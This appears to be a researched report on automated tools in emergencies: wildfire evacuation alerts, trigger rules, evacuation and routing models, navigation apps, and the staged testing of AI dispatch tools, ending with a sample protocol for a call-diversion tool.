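Genasys says it introduced new safeguards within 48 hours. The software now warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county. That would probably have prevented the mistake of 9 January, but it would not catch an alert that reaches one zone instead of two. The company says the software also compares the target area across channels before sending, which could catch both kinds of error if it works as described. The county used the state's alerting system from 10 January until 30 January, when it returned to Genasys after tests.

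Nicchitta (2026), in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, describes the county's progress up to August 2026:

| Area | Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A new evacuation plan that sets out who does what | Department heads were reviewing the final draft |
| Authority | The emergency management office reports directly to the county's chief executive | In force since March 2026 |
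| Warnings | When one zone receives an order, the fire department puts adjacent zones under a warning | In force |
| Software | Fire crews can see the evacuation zones in the program they use to manage incidents | In use |
| Drills | Duty officers practise writing alerts and dealing with system faults every month | Under way |
| Staff | 44 more posts for an office that had 37 | Budgeted, with recruitment under way |

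Nineteen months after the fires, there was still no final document establishing who may decide on an evacuation. The monthly drills are promising because they rehearse system faults, which London's ambulance service had not done for its backup server. They would be even more useful if staff had to check an outside feed to find out whether an alert had reached the right zones.

Federal rules may solve part of the problem. The congressional inquiry noted that phone companies had until December 2026 to provide alerts with maps showing the recipient's position, which would help people recognise an alert meant for somewhere else. The FCC, the US communications regulator, has also proposed a universal identification number for alerts and stricter geographical targeting.

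### Would an automatic trigger have been faster?

The delay in Altadena is the baseline for judging any automated system. A trigger rule sets a decision point that software could act on without waiting for a commander. The table applies five possible rules to the Eaton fire, using times from the two reviews. The actual decision process began at 2:18 a.m.

| Trigger for western Altadena | When the fire met it | Weakness |
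|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring zone receives an order | 9:00 p.m. | It responds even if the fire never comes closer |
| Someone reports a fire west of Lake Avenue to 911 | 10:50 p.m. | No address in the earliest reports appears in the damage records |
| Responders report a house fire that proves to be real | 12:55 a.m. | A fallen power line can set one house alight without a wider threat |
| Satellite images show fire descending into Rubio Canyon, above Altadena | 1:34 a.m. | Images came 15 to 45 minutes apart, and the commanders did not have them |
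| The main front reaches Lake Avenue | About 5:13 a.m. | It comes almost two hours after the actual order |

This comparison favours the triggers, because a good rule is easy to find once the fire's path is known. Planners in 2024 would have had to choose a rule without knowing that Rubio Canyon would matter. Even so, the choice of rule changes the result by more than eight hours, and one plausible rule would have performed worse than the commanders.

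The simplest rule, the county's new policy on adjacent zones, does best. If it had applied that night, residents just across Lake Avenue would have received a warning by 9:00 p.m., more than six hours before their order. The rule doesn't require a forecast, a satellite or knowledge of where the fire is going. A warning would also have countered a phrase circulating on social media, "The fire is moving east," which the consultants say made some people west of Lake Avenue complacent. But the warning would not have reached zones further west, and some people would have stayed until they received an order.

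More ambitious triggers would rely on forecasts of the fire's spread. Citygate Associates doubts that such forecasts would have helped. The models it describes work for vegetation but not for streets of houses, and an analyst has to correct them regularly with observations of the real fire. The wind that made the fire dangerous also grounded the aircraft that supply those observations. An automatic system might therefore fail in the fires where commanders need it most, unless its designers make it treat missing data as a reason to warn people.

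The main argument for automation is that a rule does not become overloaded. At 1 a.m., while the commanders were handling a new building fire every two minutes, a program could have counted the reports from west of Lake Avenue. A rule also leaves a record and applies equally to every neighbourhood, which would matter in Altadena, where the plaintiffs in the lawsuit accuse Genasys of neglecting a historically African American area. Citygate Associates found no sign that race, age or income had influenced the commanders' decisions or the design of the zones.

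One argument for caution in ordering evacuations is that unnecessary orders put cars on roads that people in real danger may need, and are hard on frail people. Evacuating one retirement home in Altadena took several hours because staff had to carry residents down flights of stairs. During the Eaton fire, commanders and some of the eastern cities discussed at length how many people to displace and when.

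A late evacuation order can kill people, but an unnecessary one can also do harm beyond that night by making residents less likely to obey later orders. Suppose that in a hypothetical county, a late order does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary one. Considered alone, an order is then justified once the chance that the fire will arrive exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. But if the county always issued orders at that threshold, it would be wrong about 50 times for each time it was right, and some residents would stop leaving. If 80% obey the first order and each false one lowers that share by 2 percentage points, only 60% will leave after ten false orders, and the number who stay behind in a real fire will have doubled.

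Full automation would also depend on the alerting software, which within three days had sent one alert to too few people and another to far too many. On 9 January, people noticed the mistake and cancelled the message within three minutes. If alerts were triggered automatically, a mistake might go unnoticed until a resident who had already left home questioned it.

Warnings are better suited to automation than orders, because an unnecessary warning does less harm. For orders, a trigger could prepare the message, select the zones and send both to a named official to approve or reject within a few minutes. That official should not also be directing fire engines. Citygate Associates similarly recommend appointing an intelligence specialist at the start of any very dangerous fire. The specialist's only job would be to advise the commanders on whether their strategy and tactics are working and,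 if these may be failing, to identify the necessary alerts and warnings far in advance.

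## Evacuation routes: planning models and navigation apps

Planners use evacuation models, usually long before any fire, to estimate how quickly a town could empty and by which roads. These models simulate the fire but rely on assumptions about how people will behave. Once an evacuation order goes out, drivers use navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze, which suggest a route to each driver without an emergency official approving it. The apps measure how traffic is moving, but they may have no data on the fire.

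### How a model produces a route plan

WUI-NITY and WiSE both simulate the fire, the residents' decisions and the traffic together. Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues (2024), in *WUI-NITY 4*, present the first, a free tool developed by universities, companies and public institutes in five countries. WiSE comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Chalgham, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *WiSE 2.0*, explain how it works:

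1. The user marks where the fire starts. The program calculates when it would reach each place over the next 24 hours, based on vegetation, terrain, moisture and hourly wind.
2. The program estimates the number of cars from population data and gives each one a departure time. These times depend on residents' age, income and experience of evacuations, among other things. The user also sets the share of people whom the official warning never reaches, and who therefore tend to leave later.
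3. The program loads the local roads from a public map, including their length and number of lanes. The user can close a road, add lanes or turn inbound lanes outbound.
4. Each car gets the shortest route to a shelter area. When the simulated fire reaches a road, the program closes it and reroutes the cars.
5. A traffic simulator moves the cars one by one, so queues form where too many of them meet.

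A car counts as safely evacuated if, on every stretch of its route,

departure time + travel time ≤ time at which the fire reaches that stretch.

The program repeats the simulation with random variations and reports the clearance time and the share of cars that meet this condition. Planners can then change one factor, such as the timing of the warning, and compare the results.

WUI-NITY uses the same traffic simulator and similar inputs. Its companion program, k-PERIL, takes the time a community needs to evacuate and works backwards to draw a boundary around the community. If the fire crosses the boundary, residents have to start leaving at once to get out in time. The boundary is a calculated version of the decision points that planners otherwise set by judgement. The 2024 version makes the boundary probabilistic because the wind is uncertain.

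Both are tools for planning rather than for directing traffic during a fire. Chalgham and colleagues list three uses for WiSE: designing evacuation plans, rehearsing them with responders, and explaining risks to the public. They are still working on live data feeds to prepare it for operational use. Ronchi and colleagues describe most such models as either research tools that practitioners cannot apply or commercial products with limited functions.

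WiSE also has weaknesses that would matter more during a fire than in planning. When it simulates a future date, it uses the latest available moisture reading for dead vegetation and holds it constant. For living vegetation, it uses monthly data from 2016 to 2020, so its values for an unusually dry January would be the same as for an ordinary one. An official with a 40-minute margin probably could not test several moisture values, as a planner with months to spare can.

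### How a clearance time can hide trapped cars

If 4,000 cars have to leave a town by one road that carries 1,200 an hour, the evacuation takes 3 hours 20 minutes. Adding a second road that carries 800 an hour raises the total capacity to 2,000 an hour and cuts the time to two hours, with 2,400 cars on the first road and 1,600 on the second.

Suppose the fire closes the second road after one hour. By then 800 cars have got out that way, and another 800 are still on the road or heading for it. The outcome then depends on whether those remaining cars can turn round.

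| Situation | Out by the first road | Out by the second road | Clearance time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First road only | 4,000 | – | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Both roads stay open | 2,400 | 1,600 | 2 hours |
| Second road closes, and 800 cars turn back | 3,200 | 800 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Second road closes, and 800 cars are trapped | 2,400 | 800 | 2 hours for those who escape |

If planners put the chance of a closure at 10% and assume that everyone can turn back, the average clearance time is

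0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 160 = 124 minutes.

This appears as a four-minute delay, which does not show that in one fire out of ten, 800 cars will be heading towards the flames when the road closes.

Clearance time is even less informative if it leaves out the people who do not escape. WiSE defines it as the longest time taken by any car that gets out safely. In the last row of the table, that would be two hours, the same as if the road had stayed open, but the share of cars safely evacuated, another WiSE output, would fall from 100% to 80%. The program also counts close calls, which are cars that stay less than five minutes ahead of the fire. Planners should look at these two figures before the clearance time.

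A more cautious plan would use the second road only during the first hour, for 800 cars, and send the other 3,200 by the first road. This takes 2 hours 40 minutes whether or not the fire closes the second road, and nobody is on that road if it does close. A planner who compared average clearance times would reject this plan, since 160 minutes is longer than 124. Whether the extra 40 minutes are worth it depends on how likely the closure is and whether the fire could also reach the first road in that time.

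The example assumes that everyone is ready to leave at once. If the 4,000 cars set off evenly over four hours, only 1,000 an hour would reach the first road, which can carry 1,200. No queue would form, and a second road would save almost no time. Earlier departures would help more, so a model's assumptions about households matter as much as its road map.

Some evidence from real towns suggests that extra exits save lives. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study highlights wildfire evacuation risks on Bay Area coast* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara found that communities with more than six major evacuation routes had a significantly better chance of avoiding deaths. But such communities probably differ in other ways, such as terrain, so the roads may not explain the whole difference.

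### Who leaves first

Evacuating a town in stages may not shorten the total time, because a full road carries the same number of cars whatever their order. But it can let the people closest to the fire leave first. Xie, Kinsey and colleagues (2024), in *WUI-PEM*, propose a six-step method for planning staged evacuations. Planners choose the area, divide it into zones, rank the zones by risk, define how to measure each zone's evacuation time, simulate each zone by itself, and then simulate several staged plans for the whole area and choose one.

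The ranking can be very simple. If planners have no fire simulation, each zone gets a risk score based on its distance from the fire:

risk score = (1 / distance) ÷ (sum of 1 / distance for all zones).

In the paper's example, a zone 1.5 km from the fire scores 0.50 and one 6 km away scores 0.13. Two zones 4 km away both score 0.19, even if the wind is blowing towards only one of them. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that wind and other factors matter and recommend a fire simulation where one is available. In Altadena, ranking zones by distance would have put the western ones behind the eastern ones, as the commanders did. The method is unfinished and is intended for planning and training.

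### Checks against past fires

Chalgham and colleagues applied WiSE to the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed Paradise, California, and killed at least 85 people. They entered the fire's real starting point and wind record, and assumed that the warning came an average of one hour before the fire. The model estimated that about 16% of the evacuation would have succeeded by the time the fire reached the edge of town. Responders who had been there estimated that 20% of residents had left by then.

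The figures are close, but this is a weak test. The researchers also used the Camp Fire to calibrate the model, so the agreement does not show how well it would predict a different fire. The 20% is an estimate by people busy with an emergency, not a count. Many combinations of errors could also produce a figure near 16%. For example, a simulated fire that spread too fast could be offset by simulated residents who left too early. A better test would compare where and when queues formed.

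The model's estimates for hypothetical scenarios are even harder to check. It estimates that four hours of warning instead of one would have raised the share of safe evacuations above 88%. It also estimates that closing Honey Run Road, a steep canyon route, would have raised the share by about 1.5 percentage points, because drivers would have used a road further from the fire. That gain is smaller than the four-point gap between the model and the responders. The comparison between scenarios may still be sound, because an error that affects both equally does not change the difference between them. But it depends on the diverted drivers taking the routes the model assigns them.

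Other studies show how uncertain these models' assumptions about human behavior are. Polock, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior*, used 853 survey responses from California, Colorado and Oregon to predict who would leave early, within about 20 minutes, and who would leave later. Their best model was right 62% of the time and scored 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They predicted how people would travel with 89% accuracy, but that was easier because most people go by car. They think departure times depend heavily on things a household survey cannot capture, such as visible smoke and how close the fire is.

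A group led by Washington State University compared its models of people's behaviour with the 2019 Tick Fire in California. The university's *Researchers work to improve wildfire evacuation planning* gives no figure for the error and quotes one of the researchers saying human behaviour is "really hard to predict."

*Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026) recreates the traffic during the fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, and changes the simulated road network as incidents occur. It tests controlling junctions better and reversing inbound lanes on the northern exit. In some runs, the network was full by the end of the simulation, and optimising the junctions helped only marginally. The paper calls accurate long-range traffic prediction infeasible in practice, which is a reason to distrust plans that depend on predicting queues hours ahead.

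Records from phones and traffic sensors could make such checks stricter, because they show when people left. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to study the Palisades and Eaton evacuations. The records cover only some residents, however, and phone networks can fail in a fire. In an evacuation drill, researchers can place observers at junctions and record every departure. But residents in a drill are not choosing between saving their belongings and leaving at once, so drills test a model's traffic predictions better than its departure times.

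### Why prospective validation is hard

Large fires are too rare for the kind of trial that medical dispatch allows. A county with one major evacuation every five years would need a century to collect 20 cases, and its roads and population would change in the meantime. Researchers could combine fires from many counties, but a model that works on a city's street grid may fail in a canyon with one exit.

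If 1,600 cars leave by a second road and all get out, nobody knows whether they would also have got out by the first. A trial that randomly assigned drivers to roads could answer this. It might be acceptable if officials were confident that both roads were safe, but they rarely have that confidence during a fire.

Drivers also respond to the advice, which can make a good prediction look wrong. Suppose a model predicts a two-hour jam on the main road, officials send half the cars elsewhere, and no jam forms. The prediction was useful because officials acted on it and prevented the jam. A silent trial avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether drivers would have followed the route, and a plan's success depends heavily on whether they do.

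Some of this could be tested without a fire. Football matches and concerts put thousands of cars on the same few roads every week, and organisers could follow a fixed plan and measure how many drivers take the recommended exit. People leaving a stadium are calmer and have less to lose, so the results would not fully apply to an evacuation. The test would at least show whether the traffic predictions are accurate on a night the developers had not seen.

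### An AI routing program tested in simulation

*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that accounts for how drivers respond to its advice. Every 15 minutes, the program decides what share of each group of travellers should take each route. Travellers either follow the recommendation or take their usual road, and the program uses their choices to update its estimate of how people respond. In the simulation, travellers become more likely to follow later advice after good advice and less likely after a slow detour.

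The researchers trained the program by reinforcement learning, letting it improve by trial and error on simulated evacuations. They then tested it on part of the eastern Massachusetts highway network, with four groups that each began with 1,053 travellers. The usual routes of all four groups shared one stretch of road, where an incident could cut capacity by 80%.

The score (lower is better) was total travel time plus a penalty for everyone who had not arrived after three hours. The penalty was 20 hours for each person still waiting to leave and five hours for each person still on the road.

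| Method | Average cost in hours |
|---|---|
| No guidance: everyone takes the usual road | 27,020 |
| Equal shares on every route | 7,981 |
| A calculated plan that never changes | 3,542 |
| The same kind of plan, updated every 15 minutes | 3,529 |
| The best of the simpler methods, given the travellers' true behaviour | 3,505 |
| The AI program | 3,318 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that their AI program's simulated cost was 5.3% lower than that of the best simpler method. The program also did better in the worst scenarios, and left an average of 203 people on the road at the end instead of 230. But the table shows that the fixed plan achieved 99% of the program's cost reduction compared with no guidance. In this simulation, the main benefit came from getting people off the shared road at all, which a county could do with a printed plan and some traffic officers.

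The test also favoured guidance in several ways. Incidents slowed the shared road but never closed it, and no route was deadly. Each group had an alternative that was about 0.5% longer than its usual route when the roads were empty, whereas many mountain towns have no such alternative. Although the program began each test with inaccurate estimates of how travellers respond, the researchers had trained it on simulated travellers who behaved exactly like those in the test. A real county could not train a program on the true behaviour of its own residents.

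An official could check and approve the shares for four groups and three routes every 15 minutes, but would probably approve them without checking if there were 100 groups.

*Wildfire Emergency Response and Evacuation Framework Using Drones* (Kulhandjian, 2025) proposes that drones map the fire and the roads while AI recalculates escape routes, and reports that this made escape 28% faster than static plans. The report mentions field tests as well as simulations, but its summary table presents the figure as a simulation result, and it leaves testing with emergency agencies to a later phase. The account of the evacuation results does not give the number of evacuees or the roads they used, and a county could not work out from the percentage alone how many more people would get out.

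### Navigation apps and roads that look clear

A navigation app calculates a route from a road map, reported closures and traffic speeds. In one sense the driver is the human in the loop, with full authority to decide whether to follow the route. But a driver surrounded by smoke has little time and no independent information about the road ahead, and may not know another way out.

In the two-road example, an app with live traffic data would work well at first. It would direct each driver to the shorter queue, producing roughly the planners' split of 2,400 and 1,600 cars without any official's involvement. But it would keep sending cars to the second road until the fire crossed it. If nobody reported the closure, it would continue even after that, because the road beyond the fire would be empty and so appear clear in the traffic data.

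In December 2017, when several large fires burned in and around Los Angeles, news reports described navigation apps that directed drivers onto streets near the flames, and the city's police asked people not to rely on the apps. Those streets had little traffic because residents had fled and others were staying away, and an app can easily rate a street as fast because it is empty.

Drivers and authorities now have more ways to get and share fire information through navigation apps. *Cómo comprobar en tiempo real si hay un incendio forestal* (Cuellar del Rey, 2026) explains how drivers in Spain can use Google Maps and the national traffic authority's tools to check for fires on their route before setting out. Authorities that use Esri's mapping software can share their road closures with Waze and Google Maps. More than 100 communities in the United States and elsewhere contribute closures,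 according to *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze* (Mitchell).

Sharing road closures addresses the right problem, but someone still has to notice each closure and enter it. During the Eaton fire, commanders received a new report of a burning building roughly every two minutes and would hardly have had time to update a road map. A closure that stays listed after the road reopens can also do harm, because it pushes everyone onto the remaining roads. An agency that shares closures therefore needs a person whose job during a fire is to add and remove them.

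Complaints about unsuitable routes have also continued. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) describes drivers returning from Las Vegas in November 2023 whom Google Maps sent onto a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but a sheriff in Arizona warned people about the app again in the summer of 2026. The desert case did not involve a fire, but in an evacuation, a track that an ordinary car cannot handle may be as dangerous as a closed road.

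Newer tools try to account for the fire when choosing a route. *EscapeWildFire* (2021) presented a phone app that gives live directions away from a wildfire, and noted that there was little earlier work on helping people escape in real time. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for a route to a shelter without crossing fire perimeters, evacuation areas or other hazards. If it finds no safe route, it sends the user an alert and emergency instructions.

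The routing software guarantees that the path avoids every barrier it has been given, but the path may still be unsafe. A fire perimeter that is 30 minutes old, for example, may be badly wrong in a strong wind. A message that no safe route exists is valuable if it stops someone from driving into a fire, but if the data are wrong, it could also keep someone at home who still had time to leave.

### The deaths near Bédar

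A fire in southern Spain shows how hard that choice can be, even without an app. On 9 July 2026, twelve people died trying to escape the area around the village of Bédar, and a thirteenth died in hospital. In the regional government's first account, reported in Reuters' *Spanish wildfire victims burned in cars as roads turned into death traps* (2026), the head of emergencies said officials had recommended a route or told residents to stay at home, and that the victims had taken another way out through a dry riverbed.

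Residents later disputed this. In The Straits Times' *Patchy warnings, outdated plans left victims of Spanish wildfire* (2026), five residents and survivors said they had received no advice at all. Eight of the dead came from one hamlet, where the fire had blocked the main road before reaching the houses. They left by a track. Their neighbour Bob Layton also left by a track, but he took a slightly different route and survived. His house burned down, so he would probably have died if he had followed the official advice to stay.

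Neither article mentions a navigation app. An app would have helped these people only if it had shown that the main road was blocked and which part of the track was passable. One woman said officials had told her relatives to avoid the main road, drive further up into the mountains and then double back towards the coast. An app that calculates the fastest route to the coast would have been unlikely to suggest this detour unless someone had entered the closure.

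The region had decided not to send an alert to mobile phones, because it could not tell some communities to leave and others to stay. David Alexander, an emergency planning specialist at University College London, said officials should at least have used an alert to warn people of the fire. That seems right, since even a general warning would have given the hamlet up to three and a half hours' notice, and the main road might still have been open for part of that time.

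### Drivers who keep to familiar roads

Better routes help only if people take them. A survey by the group led by Washington State University, which drew more than 700 responses in California, Oregon and Colorado, found that many people would not necessarily use satellite navigation in an evacuation and would follow familiar routes instead. The survey asked how people might behave, so it is weaker evidence than a record of actual journeys. But it fits earlier research, cited by Guo and colleagues, which found that evacuees may prefer their usual roads to recommended ones.

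Knowing the local roads protects drivers from some bad advice, such as an app's directions down a track that ends at a locked gate. But familiar roads can close too, and a district's usual roads often lead to the same junction. In the two-road example, suppose half of the 1,600 drivers whom planners assign to the second road take the first instead. The first road then has to carry 3,200 cars, and clearance takes 2 hours 40 minutes instead of two hours, even though both roads are open.

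Planners can allow for this by assuming that many people will ignore the plan and checking whether everyone still gets out in time. They can also make the second road familiar, with permanent signs and drills that use it. During the evacuation, a police officer at the junction can direct cars to the second road, including those of drivers who never looked at a phone. The officer can also stop sending cars there when a colleague radios that the fire is close.

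## Stages of testing before and during live use

An ambulance service takes enough calls to test software thoroughly before any patient depends on it. Medical researchers have proposed doing this in stages, each of which can reveal failures that the previous one cannot. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare the process to drug testing, which also starts small. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a paper about choosing heart drugs, lists six stages, which would look like this in a dispatch centre:

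| Stage | What happens | Failure it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Researchers run the tool on old calls, using only what staff knew at the time | The tool relied on information from later in the case |
| Test at another site | Researchers run the unchanged tool on another centre's calls | The tool depends on local callers, questions or habits |
| Silent trial | The tool runs on live calls while staff do not see its output | Live data arrive late or incomplete, or the tool breaks down |
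| Small supervised live use | A few trained dispatchers use the tool while a clinician checks the results | Staff misread the output, ignore it or trust it too much |
| Randomised or stepped introduction | Chance decides which calls or centres get the tool, or get it first | Patients do no better with the tool, or do worse |
| Continued monitoring | The centre keeps measuring accuracy and outcomes | The tool becomes less accurate over time (drift) |

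### What the guidelines cover

The best-known guidelines for such studies are reporting standards, which list what researchers should disclose so that others can judge a study. They do not cover how to run the study or how safe a tool has to be.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development of prediction models and tests of their accuracy | Handling of missing data, accuracy in important subgroups |
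| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale live use | Safety, how people worked with the tool |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Version of the algorithm, handling of poor or missing inputs, analysis of errors |

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) state in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that their checklist does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, and they refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, for judging a study's quality. The DECIDE-AI guideline by Vasey and colleagues does not prescribe a study design either. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials to create CONSORT-AI.

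A study can therefore follow its checklist perfectly and still be too small to show that a tool is dangerous. Olsen's *Study* reports on a review of 41 randomised trials of medical machine learning. None of the trials fully followed CONSORT-AI, although some had probably begun before it existed.

### Tests on old calls

Records of past calls often contain information the dispatcher did not have when deciding, such as a later answer from the caller or the crew's findings. If developers include this information in the test, the tool will perform better there than it can in live use.

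In *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 361,506 cases from Singapore. When call-takers recorded several answers to the same question, the researchers used the latest one. If that answer came after staff had set the priority, the model had an unfair advantage over staff.

Information can also leak from the test calls into the model. Chin, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Text Analysis to Predict Severely Injured Patients*, built a model to recognise severe injuries from calls about road accidents in Taipei. Six dispatchers and two emergency doctors suggested keywords for it after listening to all 114 recordings in the study, including those used for testing. Adding the keywords and a rule based on them raised sensitivity from 53% to 68% but lowered specificity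 from 87% to 78%. Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from words that happened to matter in those calls.

To avoid such leaks, researchers can train the model on earlier calls, test it on later ones, and cut off each record at the moment when the tool would have to produce its output. Wang and colleagues instead split their calls at random. Their data run from January 2018 to August 2020, so both the training and test sets included calls from the Covid-19 epidemic. The test therefore could not show how well a model trained before the epidemic would have performed during it.

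The researchers had tuned the model to rate cases too low about as often as staff did. It met this target on the training calls, but on the test calls it rated 8.1% of cases too low, compared with 6.7% for staff. In a test set of about 72,300 cases, that is roughly 1,000 more patients rated too low. In return, the share of cases rated too high fell from 45.7% to 31.1%.

### Tests at another site

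A model can learn local patterns that do not apply elsewhere. Another centre may ask different questions, serve callers with different accents or receive fewer serious calls. Chin and colleagues left out callers who did not speak Mandarin and callers who were not beside the victim. These and other exclusions reduced the sample from 347 calls to 114, and the results cannot show how the model would work for the excluded callers.

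A test elsewhere should also check calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of a critical illness, about ten should have one. In Singapore, 15% of cases were critical, so a model trained there might overestimate the risk in a centre where only 5% are. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." Even a good result applies only to the places and periods in the test.

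### Silent trials

A silent trial shows whether the tool works with the data it will receive in live use. *DEPLOYR* points out that such a trial can also expose leaks of future information that earlier tests missed, because the tool has to answer before that information exists.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that failed at this stage. They had trained it at a children's hospital in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which swollen kidneys would need surgery. In the test on old images, it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not 90% of the time. In the silent trial, this figure fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

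The researchers first suspected a difference in patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model hardly helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to 85%. The researchers then retrained the model, which reached 91% in a second silent trial on new patients. They needed the second trial because they had found the solution using data from the first. A dispatch tool could fail in a similar way if a new telephone system compressed callers' voices differently.

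*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most measured technical accuracy, but far fewer reported checking the output against the patient's actual condition. The international CANAIRI project is developing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

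Kwong and colleagues list questions to settle during the trial, including whether the patients or data have changed, which groups the tool helps or harms, and whether it slows down the work. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking for bias between groups and testing the tool with deliberately difficult inputs before anyone uses it. For a dispatch tool, such inputs could be recordings with a bad line, two people talking at once or a caller who switches languages.

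### Supervised use and stepped introduction

In the next stage, a few dispatchers see the output and a clinician checks what they do with it. This shows whether the dispatchers understand the tool and gives them time to learn it. The IDEAL Collaboration's *DECIDE-AI* explains that a comparison is biased against a new tool if staff are still learning to use it. The Copenhagen researchers later thought they should have trained their dispatchers more.

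A randomised trial can then assign individual calls, as the Danish and Swedish trials did, or whole centres. In a stepped introduction, all centres begin without the tool and adopt it in random order. With six centres, for example, one more might start using it every two months. Researchers compare centres with and without the tool in the same months, so that a winter flu epidemic affects both groups.

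This avoids a possible problem in Copenhagen, where dispatchers could apply what they learned from the alerts to calls without them. It also lets every centre have the tool eventually. But six centres are a small sample, however many calls they take, because calls to the same centre tend to be similar. The plan needs a rule for stopping the rollout, since otherwise every centre will get the tool even if the first ones find it harmful.

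Monitoring continues after a system goes live. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI was evaluated after development, and few of these monitored tools in live use. It concludes that monitoring is more useful when it is linked to a way to correct problems. For example, a monthly accuracy figure helps protect people only if someone is required to act when it falls.

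### How far dispatch tools have got

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18:

| Type of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Development of a model and a test on old records | 11 |
| Simulated calls or written scenarios | 3 |
| Retrospective evaluation of an existing tool | 2 |
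| Randomised trial | 2 |

None of the 11 development studies tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration, and Lee and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all of them. Of the two randomised trials, they had some concerns about bias in the one from Copenhagen and rated the risk as high in the one from Uppsala and Västmanland.

The review left out conference papers and preprints and could not include companies' unpublished tests. It still suggests that most research on dispatch tools stops after the first stage. A Norwegian model for recognising strokes, described in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), is also at an early, retrospective stage.

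Ordinary dispatch methods have not been tested more rigorously than automated tools. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of how call-takers recognise cardiac arrests. The only randomised trial among them tested Copenhagen's software. All 26 studies of dispatch protocols and quality improvement were observational. A centre that rejects a tool for lack of trials may therefore be relying on a protocol that nobody has tested in a trial either.

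### How many calls without a mistake are enough

The calculation for auditing the New Orleans voice agent also works for missed emergencies. If a tool misses none of n independent emergencies, the upper 95% limit for its miss rate, p, comes from the same formula:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the tool misses none of 300 emergencies, the upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%, so it could still be missing almost one emergency in 100. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of emergencies, or 1.6% for 300.

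For a tool that diverts callers from ambulances, only callers who needed an ambulance count towards n. Suppose a centre uses such a tool on 10,000 seemingly minor calls a year, and 1% of these patients have an emergency. A year without a miss would include only 100 emergencies, so the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 3%. The centre would need three such years to bring the limit down to 1%, although a supplier could truthfully advertise "10,000 calls without a missed emergency" after the first.

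The limit is also much higher for small groups. If 30 of 300 emergencies involved a language barrier, the tool could be missing nearly 10% of such cases even though the test found no mistakes. A call can be counted as free of mistakes only if someone has found out what happened to the patient.

### A sample protocol for a tool that diverts callers

The protocol below is for a hypothetical tool that flags 12,000 calls a year and, like Seattle's, prompts dispatchers to refer callers to a nurse line. A prompt is dangerous if it recommends the nurse line for a patient who urgently needs an ambulance, whether or not the dispatcher sees it. A dangerous referral occurs when a dispatcher follows such a prompt. The numbers are examples, and a real service would have to choose its own with clinicians and patients.

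| Part of the protocol | Rule |
|---|---|
| Version | The tool stays unchanged within each stage, and the system logs every prompt and decision |
| Excluded calls | The tool shows no prompt for chest pain, breathing difficulty, unconsciousness or a repeat call about the same patient |
| Main outcomes | Dangerous prompts and dangerous referrals, judged from crew, hospital and death records by two clinicians who do not know whether the dispatcher saw the prompt |
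| Other outcomes | Time from first call to ambulance arrival, repeat calls, deaths within 30 days, ambulance hours saved, and prompts that dispatchers reject |
| Subgroups | Callers with strong accents, callers who need an interpreter, callers whose disability affects their speech, callers who are not with the patient, and patients over 75 |
| Passing the silent trial | At most 8 dangerous prompts in 3,000 flagged calls, and at most 4 in 1,000 for each subgroup |
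| Supervised live use | Ten dispatchers use the tool, and a clinician reviews each referral within 15 minutes and can send an ambulance |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides for each flagged call whether the dispatcher sees the prompt |
| Stopping | The service pauses the tool after any death or cardiac arrest within 24 hours of a prompted referral, after 5 dangerous referrals in a block of 1,000, or if it cannot trace the outcome of more than 5% of referrals |
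| Fallback | If the tool fails, has incomplete audio or is uncertain, it shows no prompt, the screen shows that it is unavailable, and the dispatcher follows the usual protocol |
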